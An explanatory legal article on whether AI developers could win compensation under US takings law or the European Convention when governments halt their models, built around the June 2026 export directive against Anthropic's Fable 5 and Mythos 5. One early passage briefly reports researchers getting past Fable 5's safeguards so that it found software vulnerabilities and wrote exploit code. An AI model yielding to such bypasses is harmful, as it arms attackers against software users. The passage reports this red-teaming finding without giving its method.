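# Compensation claims when governments halt AI developers

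## What happens when a government orders an AI developer to stop?

A halt order is a binding government order to stop training an AI model, suspend access to it or withdraw it. Regulators have long had such powers over drugs, cars and food, but powers over AI developers are new. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. The US government had never used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legislators are now drafting bills that would make shutdown powers routine.

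An order to stop costs somebody money even when it is fully justified. The developer may ask whether the public should share that cost, since the government acted for the public's safety. In the United States, such a claim would rest on the takings clause of the Fifth Amendment, and in most of Europe on the property article of the European Convention on Human Rights. No court is known to have decided such a claim by an AI developer, so most of the answer has to be inferred from cases about other kinds of property.

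### Kinds of halt order, and who loses by them

The most valuable asset an AI developer owns is usually its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make a model work. Customers rarely see the weights of a leading commercial model. They send a prompt over the internet to a server, which runs the model and returns an answer. A government can therefore intervene at several points, and the developer's losses depend heavily on which one it chooses.

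An order to stop training takes effect before the model has earned any income. The developer keeps the half-trained weights and whatever it has learned, but the chips it reserved for the run stand idle and its rivals gain time. An order to suspend access leaves the weights in place but stops the income until the same model goes back on sale, somewhat older. Permanent withdrawal ends the income for good, though the developer can still reuse data, methods and perhaps the weights in a successor. A suspension with no end date may turn out to be a permanent withdrawal. An order to delete the weights destroys most of what the developer could have reused. If the government orders the developer to hand over the weights, it acquires what the developer loses, which looks most like the seizure of property in the everyday sense.

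A government request, even a pressing one, is not a halt order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A developer that complies with a request has, at least formally, made its own choice, so it would probably find it harder to claim compensation from the government afterwards.

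The developer's cloud hosts and customers lose money too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and when a model is halted, such hosts lose fees and may have idle machines. Customers who have built the model into their own products lose a component. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients in June, advised companies to search their sales platforms, coding tools and automated workflows for hidden calls to the two models, then block or reroute them. It also said that switching to another model might require new validation and a review of promises made to customers.

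Investors lose when their shares fall in value, and this loss is harder to measure. When the order came, a recent funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and the company had just filed confidentially for a stock market listing. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order could reduce investors' interest. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, put its pessimistic estimate of the company's value over the next 90 days at about $627 billion during the ban and about $720 billion once it ended, with a median close to $1.1 trillion. These figures are one forecaster's modelled estimates and don't measure investors' actual losses.

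### The directive of June 12

Anthropic had released the two models, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, it produced code showing how to exploit the flaw.

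Only the details of how the government moved from that report to an order are in dispute. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday.

The letter required Anthropic to obtain an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, 2026). It did not literally order a withdrawal. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not US citizens using the models at home. It was to last until further notice, under threat of criminal and civil penalties.

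The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in the affair, puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. The shutdown went further than the letter required, which could matter in a compensation claim. A government lawyer might argue that Anthropic's systems and its own decision caused the loss of American customers. Anthropic could reply that it had no other way to obey. No court has had to choose between these arguments, though Anthropic's looks stronger with a 90-minute deadline than it would with six months' warning.

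The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the models were. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out his account beside the company's. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. The company later tested older and weaker models on the same material; many found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

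Lutnick's stated concern went beyond the bypass. His letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The report also quotes a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. If that is right, the company put the model on sale with government approval and lost it three days later, which could help an owner's case in court.

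### Whether the Commerce Department had the power

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. An agency ordinarily controls a technology by publishing a rule and taking comments. With an "is informed" letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls, can privately tell one company that it now needs a licence, with immediate effect. The bureau had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found nothing novel in the tool itself but called the breadth of this order unprecedented. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the move and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

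The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from specified countries (15 C.F.R. § 744.22) and a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)). The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation fits the order badly, since the order covered foreigners of every nationality and did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

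A more basic problem is that using a model may not count as exporting it. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil counts as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user receives only answers, never the weights, architecture or source code. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to a release. Commerce would most likely reply that access over time leaks the technology itself through distillation, in which somebody puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains a copycat on the answers. The Harvard essay casts doubt on this argument. The regulations do not count sharing the machine-readable form of a program with foreigners inside the country as a release, even though a determined engineer can, with much work, recover source code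 from it.

Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, was more favorable to the government and called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Some of a model's answers might be controlled "technology", for instance if they supplied information needed to build tools for a cyberattack. He too doubted that remote use is in itself an export, and noted that in January 2026 the House had thought it necessary to pass a bill extending export law to remote access. On balance, the authority for the June order was doubtful, but not so clearly lacking that a developer could have ignored the letter.

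### The return of the models, and the Legion suit

The government lifted the order in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1 and returned to outside cloud platforms soon after.

Lutnick's letter of June 30 set terms for the return. It recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. It also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers complain that the letter set no criteria for this and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Both they and Anthropic describe the settlement at length, but neither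 mentions any payment by the government.

Fable 5 was also not quite the same product when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Those requests then go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that Fable 5 had got worse. A halt can therefore cause losses that continue after it ends, and a calculation that counts only the days offline would miss them.

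The court challenge to the directive came from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It sued the United States in federal court in Washington on June 23, and Anthropic was not a party. Legion's platform depended on Anthropic's models, and its software team included Canadians working from Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under three statutes.

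Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. The Next Web's report of the complaint mentions no claim for money. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The suit therefore did not settle whether using a model is an export. Anthropic's two statements don't mention compensation either. Someone may still have asked for compensation privately, or may yet sue for it. Whether a customer like Legion could sue is a separate legal question from whether the developer could.

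### Three remedies

Legion wanted the order set aside, which is only one of the remedies a company in this position can seek. A court sets an order aside when it finds that the government lacked the power to issue it or misused that power. The company may then resume business, but the ruling does not compensate it for the income it lost while it waited. Anthropic has pursued this remedy in another dispute. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A judge in Northern California found the designation to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In Washington, however, a split panel of the federal appeals court allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic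 asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

A second remedy is damages for unlawful government action. The company must show that the government acted unlawfully, and it also needs a rule that allows people to sue the state for money over that kind of wrong. A court's power to cancel an order does not by itself allow such a claim.

An owner who seeks compensation for lawful action accepts, at least for the purposes of the claim, that the government was entitled to act, but argues that one company alone should not bear the cost. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments under a fair statutory process, but objected that this order had not come out of one.

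The June affair shows why the distinction matters. Legion sued on the eleventh day, and a week later the order was no longer in force. A court can hardly set aside such a short halt in time to help anyone, leaving only compensation to argue about.

The Fifth Amendment covers lawful government action: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." Just compensation normally means the property's fair market value. The clause does not define "taken", and most of the American law on the subject concerns how far a government can restrict property, without seizing it, before the restriction counts as a taking.

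Article 1 of Protocol No. 1, the Convention's property guarantee, entitles "every natural or legal person", which includes companies, to "the peaceful enjoyment of his possessions". No one may be deprived of possessions except "in the public interest" and subject to conditions provided for by law and by the general principles of international law. A second paragraph lets a state apply laws that it thinks are needed "to control the use of property" for the general good, or to collect taxes, fines and similar payments. The article thus distinguishes losing a possession from being restricted in its use. Unlike the American clause, it does not mention compensation, so any duty to pay has to come from how judges have interpreted it.

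### A hypothetical developer

Anthropic's losses from the 18 days are not public, and a short suspension raises only some of the legal questions, so an invented case with round numbers is easier to work with. Suppose that a model cost $2 billion to build, is worth $10 billion and earns $200 million net a month. Its owner is worth $50 billion in total. The government then issues one of two orders, both of which we assume are lawful. Order A suspends the model for 90 days. Order B withdraws it permanently and leaves the owner with $3 billion worth of technology it can reuse.

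| | Order A: 90-day suspension | Order B: permanent withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | $600 million in net earnings | $7 billion in value |
| Share of the model's value | 6% | 70% |
| Share of the owner's total worth | 1.2% | 14% |

The same loss looks large or small depending on what it is compared with. Order B destroys 70% of the model's value but only 14% of the company's, so a court that compares the loss with the whole business will see a much milder interference than one that looks at the model alone. How compensation is measured matters as much. The $7 billion loss is three and a half times what the model cost to build, so an owner repaid only its building costs would still have lost $5 billion.

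The figure for Order A is probably too low for a real developer. It is calculated as if the model returned after 90 days with the same value and the same customers. Legion argued in its complaint that ground its business lost during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact". Three months can be a large part of a model's commercial life when a rival may release something better within the quarter.

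## What does an AI developer own that US takings law protects?

The takings clause covers only "private property", so a halted developer must first identify something it owned that the government took. The Constitution doesn't define property, so judges look to existing rules, often state law, on what people can own. The hypothetical developer's model was worth $10 billion because of the combination of secret weights, chips to run them on, paying customers, a good name and the freedom to sell. Most of these are property in some sense. A halt order removes the freedom to sell, which is the least likely of them to count as property.

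### Weights and training methods

The developer's best precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision. Companies that wanted to sell a pesticide had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency and submit test data. Monsanto challenged a law that let the agency publish some of the data and use them when considering competitors' applications. The Court held that the data were property under the takings clause to the extent that Missouri law treated them as trade secrets. The justices reasoned that trade secrets have much in common with ordinary goods, since a company can sell them or put them in trust, and a bankruptcy trustee can claim them.

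Monsanto won on only some of its data. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that applicants marked as trade secrets, and the Court held that breaking this guarantee could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted earlier, when there was no such guarantee, or later, when it knew from the amended statute what the agency could do with the data. A trade secret is therefore property, but its protection can depend on what the government had promised when the owner submitted it.

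Under both California and federal law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. The weights of a closed commercial model seem to fit this definition easily, though no takings decision has yet confirmed it. Training methods can also qualify if the developer can identify them precisely. In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) argues that AI companies depend unusually heavily on trade secrecy because their progress comes mostly from better data, more computing and accumulated know-how, which other kinds of intellectual property protect poorly.

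Trade secret protection lasts only while the information stays secret. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download has given up the secret, and may have no property right in them that a court would recognise. Its takings claim would be much weaker than that of a developer that had kept its weights on its own servers.

### Copyright and patents

Copyright requires a human author. Engineers write a model's code, so the developer normally owns the copyright in it. But a mathematical process produces the weights, and Musser concludes that the weights lack human authorship. A developer could reply that people chose the data and designed the training, and the question is open. It may not matter much here, because copyright lets an owner stop others from copying, and a halt order doesn't allow anyone to copy anything.

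Patents are probably property under the takings clause, although Musser cites two rulings against that view. In *Zoltek v. United States* (2006), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for compensation claims against the United States, held that a company could not bring a takings claim over the government's use of its patent. The court vacated that ruling in 2012, after deciding that the company could sue under an ordinary statute. In *Oil States* (2018), the Supreme Court described patents as public franchises, which the executive branch may cancel in some circumstances, but it expressly warned against reading its decision to mean that patents are not property under the takings clause.

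Patents would do little to support a halted developer's claim for compensation. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, but has never included permission to use it. A drug company with a valid patent still needs approval before it can sell the drug. Similarly, a developer that had patented part of its model's architecture would still hold the same patent after a halt order.

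### Chips, contracts and goodwill

Chips and data centres are ordinary property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court confirmed that the government must pay when it takes goods, just as it must for land. If officials seized a developer's chips, the developer would have a strong claim. But a halt order leaves the chips with their owner, who can run another model on them or rent them out. Many developers rent their computing, so they own a contract for capacity rather than the machines themselves.

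Contracts are also property, as the Supreme Court held in *Lynch v. United States* (1934), but the government can make a contract worthless without taking it. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price. During the First World War, the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output for the year, and the buyer received no steel. The Court accepted that the contract was property and that the government had made it worthless, but refused compensation because the government had taken the steel and only frustrated the contract.

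*Omnia* weakens a developer's claim for lost customer contracts, and it weakens the claim of a customer like Legion, which claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, even more. Their best answer may be *Cienega Gardens v. United States* (2003), in which the Federal Circuit found a taking after Congress removed apartment owners' contractual right to pay off government-backed mortgages early. But Congress targeted that right directly, while an order to withdraw a dangerous model targets the model and affects the contracts only as a consequence.

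Goodwill, the value of a firm's reputation and its customers' loyalty, is also property in principle. The Supreme Court accepted this in *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), but added that the activity of doing business or making a profit is not property in the ordinary sense. Owners have usually been compensated for lost goodwill only where the government took over the business itself. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Court held that the owner of an Omaha laundry could recover for customers lost while the Army ran it during the Second World War. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), a man who farmed and canned on land the government bought for a weapons range got nothing for the destruction of his business. A government that halts a model doesn't take over the developer's business, so the developer would probably have to show that officials took some other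 asset before it could claim compensation for lost goodwill.

### Permission to operate

An interest can count as property under the due process clauses without entitling its owner to compensation under the takings clause. The due process clauses prevent the government from depriving people of property without a fair procedure, and under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) that property can include a benefit to which somebody has "a legitimate claim of entitlement". In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), for example, the Supreme Court required Georgia to hold a hearing before it suspended a driver's licence.

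The Federal Circuit has repeatedly refused to compensate people who lost permits. In *Conti v. United States* (2002), the court held that a fisherman's swordfish permit was not property, because he couldn't sell it or use it to keep other boats away, and the government could revoke it. In 2005, the court also refused to compensate peanut growers for their government quotas, although they could sell them, because Congress had created the quotas and had never promised to keep them.

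Owners have tried to get around this by claiming compensation for the property they can no longer use. An arms importer tried this in *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), after the government revoked its permits to import rifles. It lost because its expectation of selling the rifles in America had always depended on the permits. In *American Pelagic Fishing v. United States* (2004), the owner of a very large trawler, which it had refitted at great expense, also lost after Congress cancelled the ship's fishing permits. Congress had put fishing in the waters the permits covered under federal control two decades before the owner bought the ship, so owning the ship never included a right to fish there.

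A government defending a halt order would probably rely on the trawler case. A developer that trained its model under today's law has a decent answer, since Americans have generally needed no licence to release a model at home. Its answer is weaker for foreign customers, because exports have long been subject to federal control and the Supreme Court held in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904) that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. The June letter to Anthropic required a licence only for exports and foreign users, so it restricted the part of the company's business where a property right is hardest to show.

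A licensing law would also weaken a developer's claim to protected property in the US, at least for models trained after the law took effect. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider a scheme in which developers would need approval to train a model, release its weights or sell access to it. They think courts are unlikely to recognise an interest in developing a model that doesn't exist yet. But they warn that money spent before training could create an expectation of being allowed to continue, since by then the developer has algorithms and an architecture. So they want the statute to define when an entitlement begins. They suggest requiring certification as early as the idea stage, and letting licences lapse unless the holder renews them, so that nobody acquires an indefinite right.

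That advice concerns due process. Mark and Scher don't analyze the takings clause, but they caution that the government may still owe just compensation if it blocks a release after a developer has spent money on the model. The money spent isn't itself property that the government takes, but judges would probably treat it as evidence of what the owner could reasonably expect, which is one part of the test for a regulatory taking.

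Under such a scheme, a developer's ownership of the weights and its right to sell access to them would probably vest at different times. The developer would own the weights as a trade secret as soon as training produced them, with or without a licence. Any right to sell access would begin only with approval and would last no longer than the licence. A developer refused approval would therefore have lost only the hope of selling access. If the government revoked a licence halfway through its term, the developer would have a better case, though the permit decisions suggest it would still be difficult to win.

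There may be limits to what Congress can achieve by attaching conditions in advance. In *Monsanto*, the Court allowed the agency to use data that companies had submitted with full knowledge of the rules, in exchange for the advantage of selling a pesticide. The government made the same argument against the raisin growers in *Horne*, but the Court rejected it because raisins are not dangerous pesticides and selling them is not a special benefit that the government confers. Whether a frontier AI model is more like a pesticide or more like raisins would be contested. The government would be in a better position to argue that it is like a pesticide if the legislature had recorded findings about the danger.

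### xAI's challenge to California

One AI developer, Elon Musk's xAI, has made a takings argument in court, though against a disclosure law rather than a halt. It sued on December 29, 2025, three days before California's AB 2013 took effect. The law requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to train their generative models, covering twelve topics such as the sources, the size of the datasets and how the developer cleaned them. It applies to models released as far back as January 2022.

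xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the essence of a trade secret is the right to exclude others from it, so a law that forces publication takes the property outright, whatever the state's reasons. If the court disagreed, xAI argued, the law was still a regulatory taking, because the company had started investing in early 2023, a year before the bill appeared, and competitors could use its disclosures to replicate its models.

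Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, was sceptical of xAI's challenge. A company can say that it filters its data without revealing how, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries. California could also present disclosure as a condition of entering its market, though that argument is weak for models already released, because their developers can no longer decline the condition. Hattingh also doubted that a company in such a young industry could reasonably have expected no regulation to follow.

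Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. He accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found xAI's pleading too "generalized" and "abstract" to show that its own were, according to the extracts in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*. xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies' datasets overlap. It never alleged there that its own were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

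The judge therefore didn't need to decide whether forced disclosure of a real secret would be a taking. His reason for refusing the injunction should also be less of a problem for a halted developer than it was for xAI. The developer could identify a particular set of weights that no competitor has, instead of relying on a general description of its data.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18. It had not published a decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. The district court has paused its own proceedings and the duty to disclose remains in force. Even a win for xAI would not necessarily help with takings, because the company also argues that the law is too vague and compels speech, and the judges could decide the appeal on either ground.

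### The tobacco recipes

In its fallback argument about a regulatory taking, xAI cited *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, which the First Circuit decided in 2002. Massachusetts had ordered tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand, and the state could publish the lists if that might reduce public health risks. The companies, which regarded their recipes as trade secrets, won. According to Musser, it is the only case in which a court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

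The two judges in the majority disagreed about why. One reasoned that publication destroys a trade secret completely and that a complete loss is automatically a taking. The other would have applied that rule only to land. He instead weighed the companies' expectations, their losses and the state's purpose, and concluded that a state needs to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before it destroys valuable secrets. A third judge dissented. The decision therefore supports the view that forced publication can be a taking, but the majority did not agree on reasoning that a later court could apply to a different kind of order. Under the second judge's approach, strong evidence that a model was dangerous would also help the government.

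### A secret that its owner can't use

In all three disputes, the owner could carry on with its business. Philip Morris could still make the same cigarettes, and xAI conceded that it might still train models on the data after publishing the details. The owners complained that competitors would learn their secrets. By contrast, a halt order leaves the weights secret but stops the developer from selling what they produce.

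A government lawyer could use this difference to argue that a halted developer has lost none of its property in its trade secrets. In *Monsanto* the Court considered it irrelevant that the company could still use its data after disclosure, because the data's value as property lay in exclusive access. A halted developer still has exclusive access. The developer could answer with *Hartley Pen* (1961), which xAI quotes, where the Ninth Circuit defined property in a trade secret as "the power to make use of it to the exclusion of the world". On that definition, the property includes use. But *Hartley Pen* was a dispute about revealing a formula during litigation, and one sentence from it is weak support for a claim worth billions.

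*Monsanto* therefore helps a halted developer establish that its weights are property, but it doesn't establish that a ban on using them takes that property. To show a taking, the developer has to rely on cases about land, ships and other things that owners kept but could no longer use as they wished, and these cases are often less favorable to owners.

The relevance of the disclosure cases also depends on the order. *Monsanto* would be closely relevant if the government made a developer hand its weights to a public agency or a competitor, and an order to publish them would resemble *Philip Morris*. An order to delete them is harder to classify, since the secret would be destroyed without anybody learning it. xAI's motion cites *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), in which suppliers had liens on unfinished boats until the government took over the boats and made the liens unenforceable. The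 Supreme Court found a taking because the suppliers had property before the government acted and none afterwards. A developer ordered to delete its weights could make a similar argument, although it would keep its training methods. After a 90-day suspension, a developer would still have its weights too, and would complain that they were worth less because competitors had caught up.

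## When does stopping a business count as taking its property in US law?

During the Second World War, the US government seized and ran coal mines, and it ordered gold mines to close. Owners of both later sued for compensation. A coal company won, but the gold companies lost because the government had only made them stop mining and had not taken over their mines. American judges still treat these two kinds of interference very differently.

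### The coal mine and the gold mines

On May 1, 1943, facing a threatened national coal strike, the President ordered the Secretary of the Interior to take possession of the mines and keep them running. Mine managers had to act as the government's agents, fly the American flag and put up placards reading "United States Property". The government kept control until October 12. Pewee Coal lost $36,128.96 over those five months and sued. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the government had taken the company's property.

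The justices disagreed about what the government owed. The lower court had awarded $2,241.26 for the part of the loss it attributed to government operation, mainly extra payments to miners that a wartime labour board had called for. Four justices upheld the award on the principle that whoever takes over a business should bear its losses. A fifth, Stanley Reed, upheld it only because the government's own acts had caused that part of the loss. The other four would have awarded nothing because Pewee hadn't shown that the seizure left it worse off. Even an undisputed seizure can therefore lead to a very small award.

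In 1942 the United States was short of copper and of the miners and machinery to produce it. On October 8, the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to begin shutting down at once, stop breaking new ore after seven days, and cease nearly all operations within 60 days. Small mines were exempt. The Board hoped that the gold miners would move to copper mines, but fewer did than it had hoped. The order lasted until June 30, 1945. Six companies sued for compensation and won in the Court of Claims, and the government estimated that it might owe between $30 million and $60 million if they and similar companies ultimately prevailed.

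In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled against the companies. Officials had never occupied the mines or used the equipment. The government only wanted the mines to stop using scarce machinery and labour, and did not need the mines or the gold. The Court reasoned that a ban on using the machinery would have closed the mines just as surely, so it did not matter that the Board had ordered the closure directly. The majority also relied heavily on the war, considering temporary economic restrictions insignificant beside the lives and freedom that people lose in wartime without compensation.

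Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, pointing out that this was the only wartime order that closed a lawful and productive industry. The government wanted the mines to stand idle and release their workers, and it got both. If the government had seized the mines and left them empty, it would certainly have had to pay, and Harlan objected to making compensation depend on "the ceremonial step of planting the American flag".

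*Central Eureka* is probably the Supreme Court decision closest to a halt order. The developer of a suspended model is much like the gold companies, since it keeps its property but can't use it to earn money. The developer could argue that the decision concerned a world war measure and shouldn't be extended to peacetime. The government could answer that it has a better reason to stop a dangerous model than it had to close the gold mines, which nobody considered dangerous. Harlan's dissent would help the developer, but no court has to follow it.

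The developer would also gain little by arguing that the order was irrational. When the gold companies argued this, the Court said in a footnote that the usual remedy for arbitrary government action is an injunction, not compensation.

### Orders to hand over or delete the weights

The Supreme Court further sharpened the distinction between seizing property and restricting its use in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Raisin growers had to set aside 47% of their crop one year and 30% the next for a government committee to sell or give away. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them the market value of the raisins, about $480,000, plus a penalty of just over $200,000. The Court held that the family owed neither, because a physical appropriation is automatically a taking, whatever its purpose and however much of the property's value the owner keeps.

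The Court accepted that the government could have limited raisin production instead, and that this would not have been an automatic taking even if it cost the growers just as much. It said that the Constitution is concerned with means as well as ends. Harvard Law School's commentary on the case, *Takings clause applies to physical seizure of personal property* (2015), adds that governments can still prohibit dangerous kinds of property, such as heroin.

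*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) extended the rule on appropriation. California had let union organisers visit farms to speak to workers for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the state had appropriated a right to enter the farms and so had taken property, even though the visits were temporary. The dissenters feared that governments would now have to pay for safety inspections. The majority dismissed this worry because agencies typically require such access as a condition of a permit or licence, according to *Supreme Court Finds Fifth Amendment Taking in State Regulation Granting Access to Private Property*, a note by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. A government placing inspectors inside AI companies would therefore be less likely to owe compensation if it made access a condition of a licence.

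Both decisions would help a developer forced to hand over its model's weights, but not one that has only had to switch the model off. The government's best reply would be that weights are a file, so a developer that hands over a copy still has its own, whereas the Hornes lost their raisins. In *Monsanto*, the Court also based its decision on what the company could reasonably expect, rather than treating the government's use of secret data as an automatic taking. The developer could respond that *Horne* quotes an 1882 patent decision, which said the government could no more use a patented invention without paying than it could use private land. This suggests that the duty to pay for appropriation isn't limited to physical objects. A developer would have a strong claim if it had to surrender its only copy, and a reasonable but less certain one if it had to share a copy.

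The claim would be even stronger if the military wanted to use the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Responses to International Conflict and Terrorism* finds that the takings clause has placed few limits on security measures, and that these apply mainly when the government requisitions private property for military use away from the battlefield.

A similar problem could arise if officials diverted a developer's rented chips to a government project. During the First World War, the government requisitioned all the electricity that a power company at Niagara Falls could produce, and a paper mill lost the water it was entitled to draw from the company's canal. The Court held in *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931) that the government had taken the mill's water right. The steel buyer in *Omnia*, by contrast, received no compensation when its contract was frustrated.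 The developer would compare itself to the paper mill, and the government would compare it to the steel buyer. A lease of particular machines would probably help the developer's case more than a general contract for capacity.

An order to delete the weights is a harder case, because the government acquires nothing. The closest modern cases concern bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire much faster. After a gunman used them to kill 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017, the Justice Department issued a rule that classified them as machine guns and required owners to destroy them or hand them in without compensation. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit rejected the owners' claims. It held that they had never had a right to keep a device that the department might validly classify as a machine gun, because federal law already banned machine guns and the department had the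 power to interpret the ban.

The Supreme Court then ruled in 2024 that a bump stock doesn't turn a rifle into a machine gun, so the rule had been unlawful. In June 2025, in *Lane v. United States*, a federal district court in Texas let the owner of three bump stocks proceed with his takings claim. The government argued that it had never demanded title to the devices, but the judge thought that, if the owner's account was true, having to surrender or destroy them to avoid prosecution was enough. The rule's invalidity didn't defeat the claim either, because under Federal Circuit precedent an official acting within the normal scope of his duties can take property for the government even if he misread the law. That precedent would help a developer halted under an authority as doubtful as the one Commerce used in June 2026.

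*Lane* only allowed the case to proceed, and the government had withdrawn its argument that the ban fell under the police power, its general authority to protect health and safety. The ruling is still a reasonable precedent for a developer to claim that forced deletion is a physical taking. The government would struggle to use *McCutchen* against that developer today, because no federal statute bans dangerous models the way one bans machine guns. If Congress banned models above some level of danger and let an agency decide which ones qualified, the government could argue that no developer had ever had a right to keep such a model.

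### The Sanders plan

The rule on appropriation also covers company shares. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the federal government take 50% of the stock of the major AI producers. He called this a "one-time 50 percent tax" and argued that developers had built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, mostly without permission or payment. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy blog, law professor Ilya Somin argues that the plan is straightforward confiscation. It makes no difference that owners would keep half, since in *Loretto* (1982) the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord accept a cable box on a small part of her roof. Somin also rejects the label "tax", because a government could equally seize a house and call it a tax payable in land.

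The best defence of the plan is that taxes aren't takings, which the Supreme Court has said many times. Somin concedes that the boundary between them can be fuzzy, but argues that this plan is clearly a taking because one of its main purposes is to give the government control of the companies. That seems right for a compulsory transfer of voting shares, but it would be less clear for a levy of the same size that the companies could pay in cash.

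Half of the hypothetical developer's stock would be worth $25 billion, more than three times what Order B costs. But the shareholders would have a good claim even if the government took only 1% of the shares, worth $500 million, while a developer that loses $7 billion because it is barred from selling its model has to pass much harder tests. Somin notes that a government could avoid the takings clause more easily by pressing companies to give up shares, as the Trump administration did with Intel, though he thinks this is open to other legal objections.

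### Total loss

Until 1922, the Supreme Court applied the Takings Clause only to outright appropriation and physical invasion of property, according to the Congressional Research Service. An owner who had lost only the use of his property could not win compensation. In *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922), the Court held that a restriction on use can also be a taking if it goes "too far".

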